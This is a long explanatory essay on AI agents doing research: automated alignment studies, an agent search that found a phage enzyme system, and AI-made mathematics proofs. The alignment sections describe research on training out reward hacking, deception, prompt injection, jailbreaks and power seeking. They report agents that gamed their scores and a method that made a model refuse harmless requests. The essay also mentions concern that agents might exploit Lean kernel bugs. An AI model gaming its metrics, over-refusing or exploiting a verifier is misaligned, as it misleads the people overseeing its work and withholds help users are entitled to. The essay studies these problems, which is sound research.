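Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague direction. One prompt suggested interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, and another suggested weighting some training examples more than others. For comparison, Wen and colleagues ran nine more agents without assigned directions. The team with directions improved much faster and finished higher. The team without them still reached almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

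To see why, the researchers sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and measured their diversity by Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family i. If all nine agents work on the same family, H is 0. If each works on a different one, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Without assigned directions, diversity soon collapsed as the agents converged on a few approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

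The explanation is plausible, but the agents in a team read each other's findings, so the nine agents are not independent trials. The comparison is effectively one team against another, and a lucky early idea could have spread through either.

Agents did worse with a set workflow than with none. Early versions of the scaffold enforced a cycle of proposing an idea, planning, writing code, running a quick test, training in full and analysing the results. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, this workflow pushed the agent straight into full training, whereas an agent without a set workflow would first check the assumption with a small experiment.

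This finding comes from development logs. Wen and colleagues say they did not validate it at full scale, and they give no scores for it. But it agrees with the motif-discovery ablation, where a minimal prompt did better than a full set of prescribed steps on the score the agents were optimising.

Based on the same logs, committing to specific ideas in advance seems to be a mistake. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of detailed ideas before the agents began, progress became much slower. The ideas clustered around a few topics, and many that sounded convincing did not work. The researchers also came to prefer agents that diagnose failures from their own training logs over evolutionary search, which uses only the score.

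A broad direction affects where an agent starts but leaves it free to react to what it finds. A workflow or a list of ideas also determines what the agent does after a disappointing result, when the agent knows more than the people who wrote the plan did.

### Other data and a production model

Wen and colleagues then tested the agents' two best methods on new tasks that involved judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the large model's judgment before training, and that judgment was much poorer for code.

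The mathematics result is good evidence that the best method was more than a lucky fit to the chat data. But with only that success and one failure, on code, it is unclear how often such methods carry over to other domains.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method it tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method above, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method with a PGR of 0.97 therefore seems not to have had a production trial.

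The label-correcting method needs the large model to have a clear preference before training, but on the production data Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues asked for preferences only as a forced choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting the model reason first might have worked better.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train it out of a small model. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU. Another model first read the code and rejected any method that used the test benchmarks or copied answers from a stronger model.

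The score resembles PGR. On each benchmark, it measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closes. The software then takes the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores

$$(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 0.40,$$

compared with an ordinary average of 0.57. If a method brings no improvement on one benchmark, its total score is zero, so an agent cannot succeed by improving only the easy ones.

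| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request that is disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
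| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should stay private | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These scores are from the benchmarks that the agents optimised for. Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten of them.

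The August agents followed a more regular cycle than the April ones. In each round, an agent read a shared literature survey and the leaderboard, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper about its choice before seeing any results. The written record lets people check the work. Chen and colleagues did not compare this cycle with a free workflow, so their results are not evidence for or against the April finding.

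They did test limits on which methods the agents could use, in experiments on sycophancy. When agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, the best methods closed 4.5% to 6.0% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when any method was allowed. When agents could also train the model to match the probabilities of a reference copy of itself, the best method closed 18.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

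### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea to write a proposal, which the team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

However, the people never saw results and could not revise their proposals, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. A second attempt might have succeeded in some of these cases. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and their revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, calls the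 human methods "one-shot".

The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. So a good human proposal, written without any feedback, was often better than anything five agents produced in their first few hours.

According to Anthropic's summary, six human ideas on deception closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods over several runs closed 85%. This compares an average human proposal with the best result of a long search. The agents' best method scored only about 20% higher than the best human proposal.

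Starting from human ideas did not help either. Thirty runs that began with a human proposal did about as well as thirty that began without one. On jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea made the search more diverse at first, but the added diversity disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final scores were no better.

This result seems to conflict with the one from April, when different starting directions helped greatly. But the human proposals were specific methods, whereas the April directions were vague. The August problems also had well-known remedies, and all the agents read the same survey of them, so they may not have needed a new idea from a human. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique.

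### How much rests on the metric

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the metric by changing which benchmarks counted towards the score. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of several. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised for a different benchmark. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but the winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the others.

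The agents were equally capable in every case. The benchmarks people had chosen determined whether the agents found a general remedy or a trick specific to one test.

The metric also has to rule out ways to raise the score without making the model safer. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and scored ten safety problems together. A model can look safer by refusing harmless requests, so they added a check against this. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 out of 100 but made the model less helpful and failed the check. The best method that passed every check reached 21.6.

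The check on general abilities in the main experiments was less strict. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The revised version therefore says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability. In both studies, some agents raised the score without solving the task, and the researchers excluded the cases they caught.

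Even a carefully built score can become uninformative near the top. Chen and colleagues audited some of the methods with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method from the middle of the leaderboard | 5.4 | 2.5 |
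| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower scores are safer. The middling methods achieved nearly all the improvement, and the best methods added little or nothing beyond that. The team audited only four methods per failure, so it could have missed a small further gain.

An early trial on a much larger model depended on Petri even more. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions and chosen between them by their Petri scores, so the result shows that it could improve that score quickly and is weaker evidence that the model would be nearly as safe in use as the released version.

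*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Raising a PGR is a crisp task, but deciding whether a higher PGR is informative about how people could supervise a far more capable AI is a fuzzy one. Nobody can safely settle that question by releasing a dangerous model to see what it does. In both Anthropic studies, people made that judgment before the agents started.

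Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", and Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. Their results are strong evidence that agents can find good methods once such an evaluation exists. They are weaker evidence about how good the base model has to be, because neither study compared different base models on the same problem with the same scaffold.

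## General agents searching viral DNA

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents searching a protein database had found an undescribed enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Agents in the alignment studies could check every idea against a score that people had written, but these agents had no such score and had to judge for themselves what was worth reporting. Biologists soon disagreed about whether the system was new and whether finding it was a discovery.

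### Enzymes beside repeated DNA

Cells normally copy DNA into RNA and use the RNA to build proteins. A *reverse transcriptase* instead copies RNA into DNA. Biologists first found these enzymes in retroviruses, the group that includes HIV, and later in bacteria and most other forms of life. Bacteria often use them to defend against phages. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* describes one such defence, which uses an RNA molecule to make long stretches of repeated DNA.

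CRISPR is another bacterial defence. It appears in the DNA as an *array*, a row of short repeats with a different sequence after each one. The cell copies the array into short RNAs, and each RNA guides an enzyme called Cas to matching viral DNA, which the enzyme often cuts. Researchers can supply their own RNA to choose where the enzyme cuts, which made CRISPR a tool for editing genes.

The new system consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene next to it and an array of evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, whose genomes are more than 200,000 DNA letters long. Each array contains 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat, each in a unit of about 200 letters. None of the arrays has the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR.

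The combination drew attention because an enzyme that writes DNA sits beside what may be a store of different RNA guides. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), only a handful of other systems share these characteristics, and all of them are programmable. So far, though, the new system resembles them only in how its parts are arranged.

### How the agents searched

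Databases of DNA from soil, seawater and other environments hold billions of protein sequences, far too many for biologists to read. A conventional search retrieves genes that resemble parts of a known system and sorts them by features that people chose beforehand. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, and his team found an earlier RNA-guided system in roughly this way. According to MIT News, they started from the structural feature of the Cas9 protein that binds its RNA guide.

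Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such a search misses any oddity outside the chosen features, so even systematic surveys end with an expert looking through the results. They asked whether a language model could do some of that review.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's scientists gave the agents one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents were copies of Claude Code running the model Claude Mythos 5. For each task, one agent planned and did the work, and another checked the result. The agents could also add tasks during the search. Anthropic's alignment teams had worked better when each agent started in a different direction, but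 here the agents divided up the work themselves.

The search lasted 21.5 hours and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, or about 227,000 tokens per session. The agents first collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases. They then looked for genes that repeatedly appear beside the same enzyme in different genomes, because such genes probably work with it. They scored 3,564 families of these possible partners and wrote 19 reports for human reviewers.

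An agent found ART during a detour from the main search. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it noticed a repeating pattern that it described as visible "by eye". After counting the copies and checking whether they matched any system already described, it searched the literature and filed a report. The brief did not mention repeats, so this is the best evidence in this case that the model contributed something the protocol did not.

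### What people did

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the type of enzyme and the database | People |
| Planning, running and reviewing the search | Agents |
| Noticing the repeats | One agent |
| Choosing which 19 findings to report | Agents |
| Reviewing the reports | People |
| Directing the later analysis | People |
| Writing and running the code for that analysis | Claude |
| All laboratory work | People |

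Anthropic says its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". That leaves out the later analysis, which Yoon and colleagues say they directed themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the two accounts and also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Amodei's version fits the technical report better. The agents decided which findings reached the reviewers, but people apparently picked ART from the 19 reports for laboratory work.

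The brief also contributed more than its length suggests, because biologists already knew that bacterial reverse transcriptases often work with a partner protein and an RNA encoded in the same stretch of DNA. That made the DNA near the genes for these enzymes a promising place to look. The same group at Anthropic works on training Claude in biology, so some of the model's skill at reading DNA may also come from biologists.

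In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that the array's DNA produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In data other researchers had published on a *Staphylococcus* phage, they found that up to 8% of the phage's RNA came from the array 15 minutes after infection. The phage probably uses this RNA, since it makes so much of it so early, but the figure doesn't show what the RNA does.

Yoon and colleagues have not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on these RNAs. A laboratory could establish a function by showing that the enzyme copies the RNAs into DNA, or that phages without the system infect bacteria less well. Anthropic still described the function as unknown when it updated its page on 28 October 2026.

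### Had biologists already found it?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in jumbo phages in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, he also said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published any of this. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told the newspaper that "many of us know about these systems."

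Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any published work describing ART. It acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, but said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the array and the partner gene. Amodei also acknowledged that a team at Stanford had already found a system similar in some ways.

Anthropic's claim therefore seems to hold for the published literature, since neither Mestre nor Shipman pointed to a paper that describes the whole system, but it does not hold for what specialists knew. An agent that searches the literature cannot distinguish unpublished work from work nobody has done.

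Mestre's more serious concern is that the agents may not have found ART independently. His team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this information. The company says it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Nobody has published evidence to the contrary.

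The records of the search fit Anthropic's account. The agent reached the array indirectly and searched the literature only after counting the repeats, whereas a model that had learned about jumbotrons might have gone to them more directly. Yoon and colleagues also traced the agent's behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. If those signals respond to repeats in general, the agent didn't need to know about ART to notice this array.

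Something in the training data may still have made the agent more inclined to find these repeats interesting. One test would be to ask Mythos 5, without access to the database, what lies next to these enzymes in jumbo phages. A correct and detailed answer would suggest that it had seen the information before. Shipman's remark is some evidence against an influence from the training data. If several groups of biologists had noticed the systems, it is less surprising, and less impressive, that an agent reading the same kind of DNA noticed them too.

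### Is it a discovery before anyone knows the function?

Even if the agents found ART on their own, some biologists think Anthropic is making too much of it. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) quotes a widely shared post in which one biologist said that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Feng Zhang, who reviewed the work before publication, was more positive but still fairly cautious, calling it "genuinely intriguing" and saying that it "merits further investigation".

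Anthropic's best argument is the history of CRISPR. Researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but nobody showed experimentally that they belong to an immune system until 2007. It seems too strict to count a finding only once its function is known, since that would mean nobody had discovered anything about CRISPR for twenty years. But people tell this story because CRISPR turned out to matter, and unusual stretches of DNA that didn't are not famous, so we can't infer much from it about how likely ART is to become useful.

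It seems fair to call ART the discovery of a genetic arrangement. Working out its mechanism would be a second discovery, and developing a gene-editing tool from it would be a third. Comparisons with CRISPR may lead readers to credit the agents with all three, although Anthropic says plainly that it does not know what the system does.

MIT Technology Review notes that AI companies present their AI as a discoverer in its own right rather than as an instrument like a microscope, and that some observers find this hard to reconcile with science's reliance on collaboration and a growing set of tools. The microscope comparison doesn't quite fit ART, because the agent chose what to look at, decided that it was odd and checked whether anyone had described it. A student who did the same would get credit for spotting the system, though not for choosing the research question or for the experiments.

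### The comparisons nobody has made

As evidence of general ability, the case has one clear advantage over program search and the designed laboratory pipelines, because no program could grade the agents' findings and no one had told them what form a finding should take. Luebbert, who develops tools for tracking virus outbreaks, observes that few rewards in biology are both easy to check and meaningful. The agents needed some sense of what a biologist would find interesting, and at least one of their 19 reports was worth laboratory time.

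How much ability this took is hard to say from one search. With 949 sessions, even a rare success becomes likely. Suppose that an agent has only a 0.5% chance per session of noticing something as interesting as ART. The chance of at least one such finding is then

$$1-(1-0.005)^{949} \approx 0.99.$$

If each session has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is still about 61%. But best-of-k sampling also needs a way to recognise the good attempt, and here the agents did most of the sorting themselves. If they had filed 900 reports instead of 19, the human reviewers would still have had most of the sorting to do. Judging the agents therefore depends partly on the quality of the other 18 reports. If most of them describe real and unusual systems, the model is good at picking out interesting systems, but if ART is the only one, the reviewers deserve more of the credit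 for selecting it.

Giving an older or smaller model the same brief would show how much the result depends on Mythos 5, and giving several biologists the same database would show how much faster or better the agents are than people. A much cheaper comparison would be to run ordinary software for detecting repeated DNA, which has existed for decades, on the DNA beside all 200,000 enzyme clusters. It would probably flag the ART arrays along with many other repeats. Yoon and colleagues could fairly answer that someone would first have to think of looking for repeats, whereas the agent noticed them without being told to. To test that ability directly, researchers could plant several kinds of artificial oddities in the database and count how many the agents report.

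Luebbert and colleagues did run a comparison on a related task, retrieving virus sequences from a public database. Their test has 120 requests with known answers, such as all nearly complete Ebola genomes collected from people in Africa during the first half of 2014. Six AI systems working on their own had average accuracies between 16.9% and 91.3%. The Ebola request should return 266 sequences, but Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 when given the same request three times. An evolutionary tree built from one of these incomplete sets dated the origin of the outbreak to 1922.

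The researchers then gave the same systems a tool that carries out the retrieval by fixed rules. All of them rose above 90%, the best reached 99.7%, and the choice of model mattered much less.

Fixed rules can do most of the retrieval task because it has a correct answer and known steps. Noticing an odd array has neither, and a tool built to return exactly what someone requests would not have reported it. The ART search could also tolerate incomplete retrieval, because missing an enzyme meant only one fewer candidate, whereas missing an Ebola genome can change the result. But to learn how common ART is or which phages lack it, biologists would need to find every copy.

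## Mathematics from specialised provers to general models

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, whereas no program could grade the agents' reports on viral DNA. The first AI systems to do well in competition mathematics relied on a proof checker while searching for proofs, but a year later general models did better without one.

### Two Olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points.

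In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the geometry problem, using a language model to suggest extra points and lines and a rule-based program to deduce what followed. AlphaProof attempted the other five. People first translated each problem into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and AlphaProof then searched for a proof step by step while Lean rejected invalid steps. AlphaProof had learned by trial and error on tens of millions of formal problems, most of which another model had translated from ordinary text. During the contest it also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

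In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model read the same English text as the contestants and wrote their proofs in English.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think; OpenAI's experimental model |
| Form of the problems | Formal, translated by people | Ordinary English |
| What caught errors during the search | Lean and a geometry program | The model itself |
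| Time | From seconds to three days per problem | The contestants' time limit |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 (each system) |
| Points out of 42 | 28 (silver standard) | 35 (gold standard) |

The score went up with most of the protocol gone, so the models must have taken over work that the translation and the checker had done. The main change was in training. By 2025 companies were training general models by trial and error to reason at length before answering, and Deep Think could also follow several lines of thought at once.

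The problems differed between the two years, and Deep Think had some special preparation, including a collection of good solutions and general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. In both years, the problems that no system solved were all in combinatorics, where a solution often depends on one unusual idea.

### How a computer checks a proof

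A Lean proof derives its conclusion from definitions and rules of logic. A number is defined as even, for example, if it equals 2k for some whole number k. A proof that the sum of two even numbers, a = 2k and b = 2l, is also even has to give a whole number whose double is a + b. That number is k + l, and Lean confirms that 2k + 2l = 2(k + l). A long proof contains millions of such steps, most of which refer to theorems already in Mathlib, a large shared library.

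Lean's proof checking is reliable as long as its kernel, a small part of the system, is correct. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became good at finding bugs in the kernel in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do so unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people. Breitner went further by writing a checker that is formally proved correct.

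A proof checker cannot establish that the formal statement means what people think it means. It also cannot establish that a written proof accompanying the code is correct. This became an issue in September 2026, when an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can develop a singularity (a point where some quantity becomes infinite). According to The Next Web, about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean and verify it (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a later paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is proved either way, but a reader who wants to understand it from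 the written version has to check that version separately.

### Scaffolds that check and revise

A scaffold can also use a language model as the checker. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model write a proof, look for gaps in it and revise it until it repeatedly passed the model's own review. With this scaffold, each of three public models solved five of the six problems from 2025. For comparison, they cite the models' scores when each wrote 32 answers and the best was selected:

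| Base model | Best of 32 answers | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |

This scaffold easily beat best-of-k sampling, which many scaffolds fail to do. This is probably because a proof can be nearly right, so a reviewer who finds one unjustified step gives the model a specific error to repair, whereas sampling discards the whole attempt. The sampling baseline also had no perfect judge to pick out a correct proof from its 32 attempts. The test had only six problems, but the difference was large for all three models.

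Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the same idea to research. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng et al., 2026) describes a generator that proposes a solution, a verifier that looks for errors, and a reviser that corrects them or has the generator start again. All three run on Deep Think. Aletheia can search the web to check citations, and it can report that it has failed. It scored 95.1% on a set of 30 very hard Olympiad-style problems, compared with about 90% for Deep Think alone with more computation. The difference is about one and a half problems, so the scaffold seems to help less when the base model is this strong.

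On open problems, the verifier missed many bad answers. Aletheia attempted about 700 questions from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and experts graded 200 of its candidate solutions. They found that 137 were fundamentally wrong and 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the question that Erdős clearly did not intend. Only 13 solved the intended problem, so experts had to read about 15 answers for each useful one.

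Lean can remove the 137 wrong answers automatically. It would not have removed the 50 misreadings, because a correct proof of the wrong statement passes every check. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose agent has a language model propose a strategy and then verifies each step in Lean. The agent solved nine open Erdős problems.

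### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x or y or not z", is true. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers brought this down to about 1.31ⁿ, which still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^{cn} steps for some fixed c > 0. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this conjecture, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

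OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Each published an algorithm that counts all the solutions in

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it falls below cn however small c is.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains the idea of Anthropic's version. The algorithm sorts the clauses into K groups. Each group a has a table W_a with a 1 for every setting of its variables that satisfies all its clauses and a 0 for every other setting. Multiplying one entry from each table gives 1 only if the whole formula is satisfied, so adding up these products over all settings counts the solutions:

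$$Z = \sum_{\text{settings}}\ \prod_{a=1}^{K} W_a.$$

With three groups, where each pair shares some variables, the sum becomes

$$Z = \sum_{x,y,z} A(x,y)\,B(y,z)\,C(z,x),$$

which is a product of three matrices followed by a sum along the diagonal. Computer scientists have known since Strassen's work in 1969 that adding and subtracting the right combinations of entries multiplies matrices faster than the obvious method.

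The new algorithm uses plus and minus signs in a related way for a huge number of groups. Two groups that share variables must agree on their values, and each such requirement is a test that equals 1 or 0. The algorithm rewrites a product of many tests as a sum of signed terms. Each term is quick to compute if the algorithm handles the groups in an order that suits that term, although no single order makes the original product quick to compute. The algorithm then merges groups and repeats the process on the result.

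Each round squares the number of groups the method can handle and multiplies the cost exponent, e, by a constant of about 1/√2. Starting from K₀ groups and exponent e₀, after r rounds

$$\log K = 2^{r}\log K_0, \qquad e = \frac{e_0}{\sqrt{2^{r}}} = e_0\sqrt{\frac{\log K_0}{\log K}}.$$

This is why the running time contains the square root of a logarithm, and also why the algorithm has no practical use. Halving the exponent takes two rounds, which raise the number of groups to the fourth power. Starting from 16 groups, the method needs 2¹⁶ groups to halve the exponent, 2⁶⁴ to quarter it and 2²⁵⁶ to reduce it to an eighth.

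Majdoddin calculates that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's proved bound first beats the best older algorithms at about 2^{33,858} clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower this to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, finds that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

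### What the model did, and what people did afterwards

Most of the ingredients were already known. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) cites work on matrix-like sums over networks and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system with an identity that Majdoddin uses in a small version of the construction. The model's contribution was to combine these ingredients into a recursion that needs less and less computation.

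According to Anthropic, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output (roughly ten million words) and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the proof also exists in Lean. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) lists OpenAI's preprint in its references as first dated 17 October. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. That bound still refutes the hypothesis, and Szeider confirms that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

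Two companies with different models reached the same bound in the same week, using algorithms that Majdoddin shows to be different in kind. It seems more likely that both companies' models had become good enough than that one company's protocol happened to suit this problem, since a well-suited protocol would not explain the other company's success. To estimate how good the models were, one would also need to know how many other famous problems the two companies tried without success.

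Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs of the result within days. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an even simpler proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Since experts could simplify the proof this quickly, they could probably have found one earlier if they had believed one existed.

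The damage to the field is also smaller than it first seemed. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) turn to an older conjecture, from 1990, and show that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^{n^{1−ε}} steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent is only slightly smaller than n. Many of the old lower bounds still hold under this assumption in slightly weaker form. Fortnow adds that the algorithms do not improve on what was known for problems such as the travelling salesman, because rewriting these as 3-SAT takes too many extra variables.

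### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the function that for s > 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

and that mathematicians extend to complex numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2. An equivalent statement is that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x log x.

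Claude's first public progress on the Riemann hypothesis came from a very loose instruction. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to take a real stab at the problem. The model did not solve it, but it raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a full proof made with Claude. The human contribution to this proof was much larger. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with a simpler setting, then steered the search towards another where he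 hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

Guidance probably explains some of the difference between the August and November attempts, since choosing a simpler setting in which to look for an idea is one of the skills that distinguish a very good mathematician. But the model may also have changed between the two attempts, and the second took much longer, so nobody can say how far Claude would have got alone.

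The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No person could referee that, so the case for the proof rests on four checks, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had examined it.
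2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it within a day and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel also checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems involved and found no errors.

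On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within about eight hours. The Lean proof was certified in a day, although it would fill hundreds of times as many pages.

Understanding the proof will take far longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove. A shorter version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November.

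### Old tools in new combinations

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used tools that were known, though apparently not in this area. "It just executed like an amazing mathematician," OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks people had made little progress partly because they believed the conjecture was true. People had to work on the written proof before it was convincing.

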